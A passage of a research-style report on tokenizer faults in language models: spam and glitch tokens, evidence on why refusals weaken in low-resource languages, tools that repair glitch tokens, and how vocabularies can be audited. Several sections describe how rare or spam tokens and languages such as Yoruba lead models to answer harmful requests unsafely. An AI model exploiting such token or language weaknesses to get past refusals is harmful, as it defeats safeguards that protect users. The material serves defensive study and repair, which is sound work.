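The two teams disagree about the languages with the least text. In Yoruba and Zulu, the accuracy of Ifebi and colleagues' classifiers fell almost to chance in the late layers of all three models they tested. They infer that the model no longer represents the harm itself, and that strengthening the refusal direction won't help. Aziz and colleagues, however, could still detect harm in Yoruba. Both teams tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B and translated their requests with Google Translate, so neither the models nor the translation program explains the conflict.

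The choice of harmless requests probably explains a good part of the difference between the two studies' results. Ifebi and colleagues wrote a harmless version of each harmful request, with the same structure and length. In one pair, the harmful request asks for a letter "inciting violence or harm" and the harmless one asks for a letter "encouraging peace and support". Aziz and colleagues took their harmless requests from a general collection of instructions. These also differ from the harmful requests in topic and style, so a direction can separate the two groups without detecting harm. The matched pairs are a stricter test but also a more fragile one, because no classifier can tell two requests apart if Google Translate garbles the one phrase that distinguishes them.

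Another difference is that Aziz and colleagues took their scores from the middle layer where removing the direction had the most effect, while the collapse in Yoruba is in the late layers. A model's middle layers could contain information about harm that is no longer usable in the late layers.

The intervention's results for Qwen partly support Aziz and colleagues. Refusals of harmful requests in Yoruba rose from 43.5% to 87.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose much less, from 39.8% to 48.6%. This could not have happened if the middle layers had no usable information about harm. But a model that refuses almost half of harmless requests in Yoruba isn't much use to Yoruba speakers. In Llama, refusals of harmful requests rose only slightly, from 20.8% to 32.7%.

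Ifebi and colleagues also found that the features that indicate harm in the lowest-resource languages lie at almost 90° to those in English, which would make them unrelated. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that a direction from high-resource languages works in Swahili and Yoruba. Noise may account for some of the angle, because a classifier with thousands of inputs and only 770 examples has many solutions that fit about equally well and can point in quite different directions. Ifebi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is correlational. They did not change any activations to test the effect, so the intervention deserves more weight on this point.

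### What the internal evidence says about tokens

These studies are evidence against the idea that poor tokens make harmful requests unreadable to the model, at least outside the lowest-resource languages. They also show that refusals can improve greatly while the tokenizer, the tokens and the model's weights stay the same.

These results don't completely rule out the tokenizer as a cause. Splitting words into small pieces might be one reason that harmful requests score lower in Swahili than in English. A correction applied in a middle layer would work whatever had lowered the score, so its success doesn't reveal the cause. To find out, someone would have to split the same request into different tokens and measure how its score changes, which neither team did.

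The transliterated requests in *Minionese* give mixed evidence that unfamiliar tokens weaken refusals. When Ifebi and colleagues wrote Korean requests in Latin letters, the failure rate of Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, rose from 14% to 98%. When they wrote French requests in Cyrillic letters, which must produce equally unfamiliar tokens, the rate was 0%. If unfamiliar tokens were enough to weaken refusals, both changes should have done so. The 0% may be misleading, though, because a model that can't interpret a request may reply that it can't help, and an automatic judge could count this as a refusal.

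Present evidence suggests that training is more likely than tokens to be the main cause of the gap in refusals between languages. The gap is large compared with the effect of glitch tokens, and models still carry internal signs that a request is harmful when they fail to refuse it. Splitting text into many small tokens quite possibly makes a smaller contribution. Nothing in these studies suggests that spam tokens contribute to the gap in languages such as Swahili or Amharic, but they could still affect how models respond to requests that contain them.

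### An experiment that would isolate spam tokens

That last possibility is easy to test. A researcher would take one model and one language, presumably Chinese, and send the same harmful requests in four versions.

| Version | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Plain | The request alone |
| Spam token | The request with a gambling phrase as a single token |
| Spam in pieces | The same text, with the phrase cut into ordinary tokens |
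| Clean token | The request with a harmless phrase that is also a single, equally rare token |

Suppose the model refuses 95% of the plain requests, 94% with the spam split into several tokens, and 90% with the spam as a single token. The text is identical in the last two cases, so the single token is responsible for the four-point difference. If the model also refuses 90% with the clean token, any rare token has this effect, and spam is only the most common kind in Chinese. If it still refuses 94%, the cause is something particular to spam, such as what the model learned from the pages where it appeared. The plain requests show whether an irrelevant phrase affects refusals at all, since a mention of gambling might well make a model more cautious.

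The model needs GPT-4o's vocabulary and published weights, which makes gpt-oss the obvious choice. With published weights, a researcher can enter token numbers directly and so control how a phrase is split into tokens. A service that accepts only text always splits the phrase the same way.

Equally rare clean tokens are hard to identify because neither a token's ID nor the length of its embedding reliably indicates how often it appeared in training. Matching tokens by how well the model can repeat them may be the best available substitute. The test should also use many different spam tokens, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual slogan. It should include harmless requests as well, to show whether a token makes the model refuse less in general or only when it should refuse.

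The number of requests depends on the smallest effect worth finding. To detect a fall from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power (an 80% chance of finding the effect if it exists), using a two-sided test at the 5% level, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 95% to 90% would take 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 430 requests per version. Correcting for three comparisons between versions raises the number to about 575. The collection that Aziz and colleagues used has 572 harmful test requests in Chinese, which is nearly enough. Every request appears in all four versions, so a paired test, which compares the answers to each request across versions, could use fewer. If the spam token removed the refusal from 6% of requests and added one to 1%, about 220 requests would be enough for a single comparison. Detecting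 a fall from 95% to 94% would take over 8,000 requests per version without pairing.

None of the studies described here includes this experiment. *GlitchPatch* comes closest. Tang and colleagues compared single glitch tokens with the same text split into ordinary tokens, on more than enough requests. To answer the question about spam as well, they would have needed a plain version, a clean token and a list of Chinese spam.

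## Repairing faulty tokens, and what the repairs reveal

Repairing a token can show whether it caused a model's failure. If the model handles the same text normally when only the tokens it receives are changed, the original token was at fault. A failed repair is less conclusive, because it may have replaced one bad token with another.

### Undoing the merge

The simplest repair is to delete the merge rule that joins two shorter tokens into the faulty one. The tokenizer then leaves the shorter tokens separate, and the model never receives the faulty token.

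In *GlitchPatch*, published in October 2026, Tang and colleagues tried this on all the glitch tokens in two models, meaning every token that failed a GlitchQuiz test of repetition, spelling or counting. Deleting the merges fixed 36.82% of these tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 40.73% in Qwen3.8-27B, but it also broke 9.73% and 6.48% of the normal tokens. There are far more normal tokens than glitch tokens, so both models ended up with more glitch tokens than before. In Llama, that is about 8,100 tokens fixed and 10,300 broken.

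The damage comes from merges that several tokens share. In Qwen's vocabulary, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer has to form it before it can form "Infrastructure", a normal token. Once the merge rule for "rastructure" is removed, the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model fails the tests on it.

Deleting more merge rules doesn't reliably help. Also deleting the rules for each token's two parts lowered the share of fixed tokens to 33.14% in Llama and raised it to 44.23% in Qwen. Going one step further back raised it to 37.84% in Llama and lowered it to 38.61% in Qwen. The number of broken tokens grew at every step.

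The toy corpus from the first section shows why the best depth varies. Undoing the last merge of the slogan WXYZ leaves W and XYZ, and XYZ is a leftover that would never have appeared in training. Undoing one more merge leaves W, X and YZ, and YZ is an everyday word. For another token, the first split might already give two everyday words.

The side effect may be smaller for spam tokens. A long slogan is usually at or near the end of its chain of merges, and any longer token that contains it is probably a slogan too, so deleting the merges that produce these slogans should break few useful tokens. Anyone could check this in GPT-4o's vocabulary, but Tang and colleagues did not test a model that uses it.

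### How GlitchPatch chooses a replacement

GlitchPatch, the repair that Tang and colleagues propose, builds a table that maps each glitch token to a sequence of normal tokens that spells exactly the same text. It does not change the merge rules.

To find candidates, the program looks for every way to split the token's bytes, in order, into tokens that passed all three GlitchQuiz tests. The pieces don't have to come from the token's own merge history. Restricting the search to that history lowered the share of fixed tokens in Qwen3.8 from 87.50% to 73.82%.

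Some tokens have dozens of candidates, so the program first ranks them with a score that takes little compute, then fully tests the best eight. The score adds up how often each piece fails on a few extra prompts and how often each neighbouring pair fails, with a small penalty for length.

A candidate must first pass three questions, one each on repetition, spelling and counting. The program then asks 12 more and calculates the candidate's utility:

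U = N_fix / m − κ × N_reg / m₊ − λ × Δ / B

Here m is the number of questions (12), and m₊ is the number the model answers correctly with the original token. N_fix is the number of wrong answers that the replacement corrects, and N_reg is the number of right answers that it makes wrong. Δ is the number of tokens that the replacement adds, and B is the most it may add (8). The researchers set κ to 2 and λ to 0.02.

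Suppose a model answers 5 of the 12 questions correctly with the original token. The counts for two candidates are invented.

| Candidate | Corrected | Spoiled | Added tokens | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pieces | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6/12 − 0 − 0.02 × 1/8 ≈ 0.50 |
| Three pieces | 7 | 1 | 2 | 7/12 − 2 × 1/5 − 0.02 × 2/8 ≈ 0.18 |

Both candidates bring the model to 11 correct answers out of 12. The two-piece version scores much better because the formula's penalty for a spoiled answer is, in this case, 4.8 times its reward for a corrected one, while length has little effect.

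The winning candidate must have a utility above 0.05 and then pass four questions that weren't used to choose it. If it fails any of them, the program keeps the glitch token rather than trying the runner-up, because testing candidates until one passed would make this last check less independent.

The program leaves the worst tokens unrepaired. If a model gets all 12 questions wrong with the original token, m₊ is zero and the program cannot calculate a utility. This happened to only about 0.1% of Qwen3.8's glitch tokens, although a model can get some of these questions right by luck, such as whether a token's length falls within a given range.

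When someone uses the model, the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens as usual. The program then looks up each token ID in the table and substitutes the replacement if there is one. "Infrastructure" has its own ID, which isn't in the table, so it reaches the model unchanged.

### Results on ten models

GlitchPatch fixed an average of 85.10% of the glitch tokens across ten models, ranging from 80.50% to 91.04%. The average share of glitch tokens in the vocabulary fell from 14.88% to 2.27%. No normal token broke, but this follows from the design, which never changes a normal token's ID.

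The choice of pieces accounts for much of this success. When Tang and colleagues replaced each glitch token with the two parts it came from, again without touching normal tokens, they fixed 38% to 44% of the glitch tokens in three models. Cutting the tokens into single characters or bytes fixed at most 54%, even with no limit on length. Making the pieces small is therefore not enough, because the model also has to handle them well in combination.

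The 85% overstates how many of the original tokens were faulty. Cutting any long token into pieces could make it easier to spell or count, just as a word is easier to spell when it is split into syllables. Repetition is a more informative test, and GlitchPatch fixed 82.2% of the tokens that failed it. Even this figure is hard to interpret, because the study doesn't include a comparison with normal tokens that happen to fail a single prompt.

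Stronger evidence comes from the text that follows a glitch token. The researchers measured how well each model predicted the next 32 tokens, which were identical with and without the repair. The repair reduced the prediction loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities, by 3.8% on average. A word's spelling is of little use for predicting the rest of a passage, so the repair must also have given the models better information about the word's meaning.

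The gains were smaller on the more realistic question, copying and coding tasks described earlier, where the average accuracy of five models rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. In one example, a model mistook "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, for a fort-building game until GlitchPatch split the name.

The repair takes little computing time. Building the table took between 22 minutes and about two hours per model on eight A100 processors, and the average response took less than 0.1% longer. But the table works for only one version of a model, so the developer has to rebuild it after any further training.

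### Repairs inside the model

GlitchPatch doesn't require access to a model's weights, but whoever uses it must be able to change the token IDs before they reach the model. A company can do this for its own model, but a customer who can only send text cannot. Three other repairs change what happens inside the model, so they also require access to its internals.

GlitchProber repairs glitch tokens by correcting the activations they produce. It first uses a sample of normal tokens to find neurons (single units in a layer) that are active for over 99% of those tokens, and others that are active for none. When the model processes a glitch token, GlitchProber raises the activations of the first group and reduces those of the second. In Llama 2, it makes these changes in layers 19 to 28 of 32, because changes very close to the output made the repair less effective.

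Zhang and colleagues report that their tool, GlitchProber, repaired an average of 50.06% of glitch tokens across five models. They tested only whether the models could repeat the tokens. The repair lowered Llama 2's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 45.3% to 41.7%.

GlitchEdit changes a glitch token's embedding. The version that Tang and colleagues tested for *GlitchPatch* mixes it with the embeddings of one to ten nearby normal tokens. The edit adds no time to a response, but in a model with tied embeddings it also changes how likely the model is to write the token. In the paper that introduced GlitchEdit, Tang and colleagues report that it maintained overall performance.

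*GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) adds a small trainable module to the later layers and leaves the original weights unchanged. The module uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which stores a change to a large table of weights as the product of two narrow tables. A table in Llama 2 with 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns holds about 45 million numbers, but the two narrow tables together hold only about 60,000. A switch turns the module on only when the prompt contains a known glitch token.

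GlitchCleaner repaired 86.88% of glitch tokens on average, but Fan and colleagues tested it on the same tokens and prompt they had used to train it, so part of this result may be memorisation. The side effects were small. Average scores on school mathematics and general knowledge changed by less than half a point, and Llama 2 slowed from 66.3 to 62.8 tokens per second.

Tang and colleagues tested all four methods on the same ten models, using the three GlitchQuiz tasks.

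| Repair | What it changes | Share fixed | Normal tokens broken | Extra response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchPatch | Token IDs in the input | 85.1% | 0 | Under 0.1% |
| GlitchCleaner | Added module | 70.7% | 713 | About 1% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 58.4% | 182 | None |
| GlitchProber | Activations | 24.6% | 382 | About 9% |

(The broken tokens are totals for all ten models, out of nearly 1.6 million normal tokens.)

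The team that ran this comparison also built the winning method, and its lead researchers built GlitchEdit too. The results also clearly depend on how each method is implemented. Fan and colleagues measured a much larger slowdown for GlitchProber, from 66.3 to 11.8 tokens per second, but they used a simple version of it. They also found that GlitchProber cut one model's mathematics score from 40.7% to 11.2%, while four other models stayed within about two points of their original scores.

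### Fixed tokens and unsafe answers

Repetition, spelling and counting are very different from refusing a harmful request. Tang and colleagues also tested all four repairs on the harmful requests described in the previous section. The table compares those results with the share of glitch tokens that each repair fixed in the same three models.

| Repair | Glitch tokens fixed | Requests with unsafe answers | Reduction in unsafe answers |
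|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 23.4% | |
| GlitchProber | 26.3% | 21.2% | 9% |
| GlitchCleaner | 73.3% | 15.6% | 33% |
| GlitchEdit | 59.5% | 8.8% | 62% |
| GlitchPatch | 86.7% | 6.1% | 74% |

GlitchCleaner fixed more tokens than GlitchEdit but prevented far fewer unsafe answers. The two percentages for each repair should be similar if unsafe answers came only from a failure to read the token, but GlitchCleaner's differ. GlitchCleaner's module may have learned to answer the test questions without learning to read the tokens in other contexts.

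GlitchEdit prevented more unsafe answers than expected from its modest score, perhaps only because it targets unsafe behaviour directly. Alternatively, an abnormal embedding may disturb the model even when spelling is irrelevant. Mixing in normal embeddings could then remove the disturbance without providing information about the token's spelling.

GlitchPatch gives the clearest result because it changes neither the text nor the model. But even this test measures unsafe answers, not refusals. The researchers also don't report how the repairs affected harmless requests.

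### Tokens in other languages

None of these studies reports how well its repair works for tokens in languages other than English. The ten models in *GlitchPatch* include GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-VL2, which have Chinese developers and presumably many Chinese tokens. GlitchPatch fixed 83.0% and 84.5% of their glitch tokens, close to the ten-model average. This is mildly encouraging, but most of the fixed tokens could have been English or code.

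Fan and colleagues tested GlitchCleaner on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, and the scores of three models changed by less than one point. This shows that the module did little harm to the models' general ability in Chinese, but not that it repaired Chinese tokens.

Input repair could be less effective outside English because it relies on the model processing unusual token splits correctly, which models do less well in many other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi found that accuracy generally fell further as they split text into smaller pieces, with large drops for Llama 3.1 in German, French and Portuguese. GlitchPatch usually changes only one token in a prompt and tests each replacement first, so it should reduce accuracy less.

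Ghosh and Jyothi made models more tolerant of variation in how text is split into tokens by using LoRA to train them on text split in many different ways. Training on English alone helped even in other languages. A systematic mixture of splits gave the best results overall.

The closest thing to a repair test on spam tokens is the 2024 experiment in which GPT-4o wrote sentences from Chinese phrases, given first whole and then as separate words. Applying GlitchPatch to gpt-oss would be a cleaner test, because it would not make the task easier. Most long spam tokens should have several possible replacements that spell the same text, since Chinese characters and common words usually have their own tokens. In Qwen3.8, GlitchPatch fixed 93.8% of the glitch tokens with four to ten possible replacements and 85.4% of those with one to three.

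### Keeping spam out of the output

The people who saw lottery slogans in Codex and ChatGPT had not typed any, so a repair that acts on the prompt would not have helped them. GlitchPatch explicitly leaves such output failures to the original model. GlitchCleaner's module would not have activated unless the prompt contained some other glitch token.

A developer can stop a model from writing particular tokens by setting their probability to zero at every step. This requires no training, and the Tsinghua team's list of 912 polluted tokens would be a reasonable start. The model could still write the phrases on that list in pieces, both ordinary ones such as "watch online" and spam slogans. But a model that falls back on a single spam token may be less likely to assemble the same phrase from several tokens.

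Blocking spam tokens makes the right token more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a model should write a control token but gives it a probability of only 30%, with 40% going to spam tokens and 30% to other wrong tokens. After the developer blocks the spam, the control token and the other wrong tokens each rise to 50%. The model would then make a mistake 50% of the time instead of 70%, and a failed tool call would contain some other nonsense instead of spam.

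A more selective filter could block tokens by language. *Language Confusion Gate* (2026) describes a small add-on that predicts which groups of languages fit the text and blocks the others only when necessary. It relies on the finding that language mixing is infrequent and that tokens in the right language are usually among the model's most likely choices. Such a filter might have removed Chinese slogans and stray Armenian from an English conversation. It would be less useful to someone writing in Chinese, because a Chinese casino slogan would match the language of the conversation.

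Further training could address the missing control tokens themselves, but careless training can damage a model's other abilities. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 3,000 examples of repeating tokens, its general knowledge score fell from 45.3% to 22.9%, which is no better than guessing on a test with four options. Its success rate on programming problems fell from 12.9% to 0.9%. Fan and colleagues saw milder losses from a similar approach, an average of 6 points in mathematics and under 2 in general knowledge. Both teams used very narrow training data, and a developer would normally mix in ordinary text to limit such losses.

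A new vocabulary without the spam would remove these tokens permanently. This is easiest with a new model, since an existing one has learned its embeddings for the old tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi point out that pruning or replacing a vocabulary after training also changes how the tokenizer splits text, so the model has to process unfamiliar token sequences, which is often harder in languages other than English.

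Removing only the spam tokens would affect very little text. Without retraining the model, a company could delete the merges for those tokens, so that the tokenizer never produces them, and block their IDs in the output, so that the model never generates them. Chinese users would pay for an extra token or two when they typed one of the affected phrases.

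## How a tokenizer can be audited before and after release

A tokenizer audit looks for tokens that don't belong in a vocabulary or that a model handles badly. The methods described so far fit into six steps, which begin before the vocabulary exists and continue after people start using the model. What the developer has published determines how many of these steps an auditor can carry out.

| Step | Developer | Outsider with the weights | Outsider with the vocabulary and paid access |
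|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the text | Yes | No | No |
| Label the tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check the weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Test repetition and explanation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test refusals | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Watch the output | Yes | Own use only | Own use only |

Someone who has only the vocabulary file and can't send prompts to the model is limited to labelling.

### Cleaning the text

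Of the six steps, only cleaning can keep a bad token from forming. *KORMo* (2025), which describes an open Korean language model, shows how checking draft vocabularies can lead to cleaning. The developers compared harmful tokens, such as toxic or biased expressions, in their own drafts and in several commercial Korean models. The HyperCLOVA X models had relatively many. The drafts had comparatively few, but the developers still left all web-crawled text out of the final tokenizer's training data. This removes forum posts and other informal writing along with the spam, so some everyday words may lose their tokens.

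Finer filters also make mistakes. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes several rounds of cleaning for a Tamil model's training text. At one point, new junk filters were discarding legitimate code, mathematics and Tamil prose while still letting through Tamil text garbled by old fonts. Another rule removed 13,521 documents for having very long lines, but a spot check found that most were legitimate mathematics pages. The developers then limited the rule to lines with almost no spaces. That works for Tamil but would delete nearly all Chinese and Thai text. Developers therefore need separate filters for each language, and someone who reads the language to check what they remove.

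Removing duplicate pages does not remove repetition within a page. All 67 copies of the gambling phrase on the Chinese news page would survive. Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much one document can add to a pair's count. With a limit of one, this page would count once, but a slogan on 10,000 different pages would still count 10,000 times.

They also recommend preparing the tokenizer's training text, the model's training text and users' input in the same way, and making the tokenizer's text representative of the model's. If the two have to differ, it is safer for the tokenizer's text to be cleaner. The tokenizer then splits spam into ordinary tokens that the model has learned well from other text.

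The cost is modest because tokenizers learn from small samples. The Tamil model's sample had only 930 million characters.

### Labelling the tokens

An audit can start with an automatic check that converts each token to text and back, and reports any token that doesn't return with the same ID. Land and Bartolo found over 1,400 emoji tokens in Cohere's Command R that fail this test, so no ordinary text can produce them. They also reported a similar fault in Google's Gemma, and its developers then released a fix.

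The check can't detect spam, because a casino slogan returns with its own ID. Native speakers have to read the tokens to find it, starting with the longest in each script. The labour is cheap. Zhang and colleagues paid 12 people six dollars an hour to label GPT-4o's Chinese tokens, which took each person a little over six hours and cost about $430 in total.

An audit that checks only the longest tokens would miss short advertisements, including the 139 polluted Chinese tokens that are only two characters long. Labellers can also miss a phrase's second meaning if they don't search for the phrase online.

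### Checking the weights and testing the tokens

A developer can look for under-trained tokens before the model is finished. In *From Where Words Come*, Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) compared tokenizers for computer code by training models with only 100 million parameters on two processors. They added three tokens that never appeared in the training text to serve as reference points for the embeddings of unused tokens.

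A very small model with an ordinary BPE vocabulary failed the repetition test on 640 of its 646 most suspicious tokens. The much larger OLMo model failed on 175 of 993. Their vocabularies and bodies of text differ, but a very small model is also likely to fail more often. A test run with a small model is therefore better for comparing two draft vocabularies than for predicting how many tokens a large model will get wrong.

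An audit also needs people who can read the languages of the flagged tokens. Chizhov and colleagues examined the 2% of tokens in Qwen2.5 Coder that looked least trained, and 2,819 of them, or 92.9%, contained non-Latin characters. An engineer who reads only English could not tell which of these are rare words, broken fragments or advertisements.

The weights can also make a spam token look well trained. Some lottery phrases in gpt-oss have large embeddings, but the model still can't translate them. The next step is therefore to ask the model to repeat and explain each flagged token, along with a clean token of the same length and a similar ID. Without the clean tokens, an auditor can't tell whether the model failed because the token is bad or because the task is hard.

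Outsiders can find some candidates even for a closed model. Land and Bartolo searched the public tokenizer of Anthropic's Claude 2 for long tokens contained in even longer ones, such as "CandidateFaciNum" in "iCandidateFaciNum", since these are often leftovers. Claude 2.1 had trouble with some of these strings, but the Claude 3 models, which appear to use a different tokenizer, handled them all.

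### Testing refusals and watching the output

The refusal test uses the four versions of each harmful request from the experiment on spam tokens. An outsider who can send only text cannot use the version that splits the spam phrase into pieces. Grading the answers takes more work than any other part of the audit. The test covers only the languages and requests prepared for it.

After release, a developer can compare the token IDs a model outputs with the list of flagged tokens, which takes almost no computing time. A good rule is to report a flagged Chinese token only when the rest of the conversation contains no Chinese. Reporting every change of language would raise too many false alarms, because models often mix languages for other reasons. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the full report on the ten-language test led by Singapore, records mixed-language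 answers in every language except English and French.

Such a rule would have caught the slogans in Codex and ChatGPT's titles. It would miss the same fault in a Chinese conversation, and any slogan the model wrote in several smaller tokens. A company that builds on someone else's model can search its output text for the phrases, which also catches slogans split across several tokens.

### An example with 200,000 tokens

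This example uses real counts for GPT-4o's vocabulary where they exist. It starts with the four groups of tokens that most need human readers: 3,920 Chinese tokens of two or more characters, 2,346 Korean, 3,947 in Devanagari and 2,095 in Bengali script, for a total of 12,308. The Tsinghua team covered 3,920 tokens in 72 hours of work, or about 54 an hour. At that rate, all four groups would take about 226 hours.

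Checking the other 187,692 tokens at that rate would take about 3,450 hours, so the auditor uses a detector first. Suppose the detector finds 95% of spam tokens and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, and 200 of these tokens are spam. All three numbers are invented. The table compares the result with the same detector's result on GPT-4o's long Chinese tokens, where spam is common.

| | Long Chinese tokens | Tokens not read by hand |
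|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1,660 | 187,692 |
| Spam tokens | 773 | 200 (invented) |
| Spam tokens found | 734 | 190 |
| False alarms | 9 | 1,875 |
| Share of flagged tokens that are spam | 99% | 9% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. If p is the share of tokens that are spam, s the share of spam that the detector finds and f the share of clean tokens that it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged tokens that are really spam is

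s × p / [s × p + f × (1 − p)]

When the share of spam tokens, p, is very small, most flagged tokens are false alarms. Reducing the false alarm rate, f, from 1% to 0.1% would leave 187 false alarms, and about half of the flagged tokens would be spam. Zhang and colleagues don't report f for their detector, and they trained it only on Chinese, so an auditor would have to measure f separately for each language.

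Even if the detector has a 1% false-alarm rate, people need to check only the 2,065 tokens it flags instead of 187,692. But it needs a web search for every token, which would cost about $1,900 at a hypothetical price of one cent per search.

Suppose the human readers also find 60 spam tokens (another invented number) in Korean, Devanagari and Bengali. Adding these to the 912 polluted Chinese tokens and the 190 from the detector gives 1,162 flagged tokens for the later steps.

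| Step | What goes in | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Label by hand | 12,308 tokens | 226 hours |
| Check the detector's results | 2,065 tokens | 38 hours |
| Check the weights | 4,000 tokens (the lowest 2%) | 12,000 short prompts |
| Test repetition and explanation | 1,162 flagged and 1,162 clean tokens | 4,648 short prompts |
| Test refusals in one language | 575 requests in four versions | 2,300 answers to grade |

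If the flagged tokens fail the repetition test as often as the polluted ones did in GPT-4o, 532 of them will fail, almost enough to put a different one in each of the 575 requests. Grading the refusals would take 77 hours for one language if each answer took two minutes, which is an assumed figure. A language model could do most of the grading, and people could check a sample.

False alarms also affect the monitoring of output. Suppose a service sends 10 million answers a day, 10 of them contain a misplaced slogan, and the rule wrongly reports another 100 (all invented figures). Only about 9% of the reports are correct. The developer can still monitor the daily number of reports without investigating each one, because a fault that suddenly produced 200 slogans a day would nearly triple it.

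### Better ways to build a vocabulary

Developers can also change BPE itself. Two methods from 2024 remove the leftover tokens that BPE normally keeps. *BPE Gets Picky* describes one of them, Picky BPE, which checks both parts of every new token. For each part, it divides the number of times the pair occurs by the part's total occurrences, and deletes the part if the result reaches a threshold such as 0.9.

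In the toy corpus from the first section, W and XYZ merge into the slogan WXYZ. XYZ occurs 10 times, always after W, so its score is 10/10 and Picky BPE deletes it. YZ, an everyday word, scored only 10/12, or 0.83, when it merged with X one round earlier, so it stays. The slogan also stays, because it isn't part of anything longer.

After each merge, *Scaffold-BPE* compares how often each part still occurs on its own with the count of the next pair waiting to merge, rather than with a fixed threshold. If the part is rarer, the tokenizer uses it only to build longer tokens and does not pass it to the model. In the toy corpus, this hides XYZ but again keeps the slogan. It also hides YZ, which has only 2 occurrences left when the next pair has 10, though YZ could return in a later round.

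Neither method seems to reduce performance, and both may improve it a little. Translation scores with Picky BPE were about the same as with ordinary BPE. A model with 6.7 billion parameters scored 2.1 and 2.9 points higher on two question sets with Scaffold-BPE. But neither is designed to keep genuinely frequent phrases, such as spam slogans, out of the vocabulary.

Chizhov and colleagues take a different approach and count sources as well as occurrences. In one version, a pair's priority is

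F × log R

where F is the number of times it occurs and R is the number of code repositories that contain it. A pair found in only one repository gets a priority of zero, because log 1 = 0. For web text, R could be the number of websites. The table applies this to the toy corpus, assuming that each ordinary sentence comes from a different site.

| Pair | Count | Priority if all the spam is on one site | Priority if the spam is on ten sites |
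|---|---|---|---|
| Y + Z | 12 | 12 × log 3 ≈ 13.2 | 12 × log 12 ≈ 29.8 |
| W + X | 10 | 10 × log 1 = 0 | 10 × log 10 ≈ 23.0 |
| A + B | 6 | 6 × log 6 ≈ 10.8 | 6 × log 6 ≈ 10.8 |

BPE never builds the slogan if one site carries all the spam, but if ten sites carry it, BPE builds the slogan before the everyday word AB, as it did originally. Spammers plant their phrases on other people's websites, so this method would probably stop some slogans but not the most widespread ones.

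On code, the best version of the method multiplies the priority by the number of programming languages that contain the pair. It reduced the number of tokens failing the repetition test from 640 to 44 and split new code into slightly fewer tokens. Chizhov and colleagues think the method could work for ordinary text without the language count, but they haven't tested this. Unlike with Picky BPE and *Scaffold-BPE*, the finished tokenizer splits text in the normal way, so developers don't need new software to use it.

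Two methods for Indian languages and Sinhala change which pieces of text can merge. *Separate Before You Compress* (2026) builds tokens from whole syllables in Sinhala and Devanagari. A test on 1.5 million sentences found no glitch tokens, and only 1,394 of 128,001 tokens went unused. The test examined how the tokenizer split text, not how a model handled the tokens, and an advertisement made of whole syllables would pass it.

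*MUTANT* (2025) lets tokens in the last 10% of the vocabulary span several words. In small Llama models, this produced far fewer tokens that looked under-trained than ordinary BPE did. It could make spam worse, however, because spaces would no longer keep a Hindi slogan from becoming a single token. Developers who want such tokens should clean the text first.

### Why developers keep old vocabularies

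A finished model's embeddings work only with the vocabulary it was trained on, and even smaller changes than replacing that vocabulary are risky. Tang and colleagues note that most companies run a fixed version of a model in a system they have already tested, and that changing the model's internals can invalidate those tests. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a new vocabulary also affects customers' bills.

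Developers often reuse an existing vocabulary even when they start a new model, which is the obvious time to change it. Reuse can increase the number of under-trained tokens. Land and Bartolo confirmed 49 and 67 such tokens in two versions of GPT-2, but 200 in GPT-J and 103 in Phi-2, which other organisations built with GPT-2's vocabulary. The likely reason is the same mismatch in training data as in OLMo.

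Sun and colleagues show that a developer can remove some leftover tokens from an existing model without retraining it. Their program, LiteToken, splits each leftover into smaller parts and then merges the parts again without using any leftovers. For example, " cor" and "ruptions" become " corruption" and "s". LiteToken also stops the model from writing the removed tokens. This works because leftovers rarely occur in normal text.

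LiteToken wouldn't select a spam slogan for removal, because a slogan that isn't part of any longer token gets the highest possible score for independent use. But a developer could give LiteToken a list of slogans from the labelling step to remove, and then test how well the model handles the shorter tokens that replace them.

### What developers and safety institutes report

*KORMo* and *Agaram 2.5B* each describe only part of an audit. In *KORMo*, the Korean developers compared harmful tokens across vocabularies before choosing one, and in *Agaram 2.5B*, the Tamil developers published the composition of their tokenizer's training sample. Both papers give outsiders information that a vocabulary file doesn't contain.

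Safety institutes have so far tested what models write rather than their tokenizers. The exercise that Vij and colleagues describe tested whether safeguards hold across languages, whether refusals are helpful, and whether a language model can grade the answers reliably. Because it examined only outputs, it could detect weak refusals in Korean but couldn't show whether the tokenizer contributed to them. The resulting advice to developers is to train and test models with more text originally written in each language, along with the usual English tests.

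A description of a model's training data wouldn't fill this gap, because the tokenizer may come from different text. A rule or a buyer's checklist would have to cover the tokenizer separately, including its sources, the filters used for each language, and the number of tokens that native speakers had read and flagged. The most useful disclosure is the vocabulary itself, since nobody could have found GPT-4o's spam without it. But publishing the vocabulary could also reveal information that a company may prefer to keep secret. The research on membership inference concerns attacks that use a tokenizer to work out whether a particular dataset was in its training text.

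### Whether an audit is worth the money

The main argument against prioritizing audits is that few people ever type these tokens, while the large differences in refusals between languages probably come mostly from training. Audits also take up the limited time of native speakers, whom developers need for safety work. In the 264 hours of labelling in the example, these speakers could instead grade about 7,900 answers at two minutes each. That is a substantial amount of safety testing, given that the ten-language exercise needed over 6,000 newly translated prompts.

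This argument is convincing for weak refusals in Swahili or Amharic, and a developer who can afford only one of the two should choose multilingual safety training.

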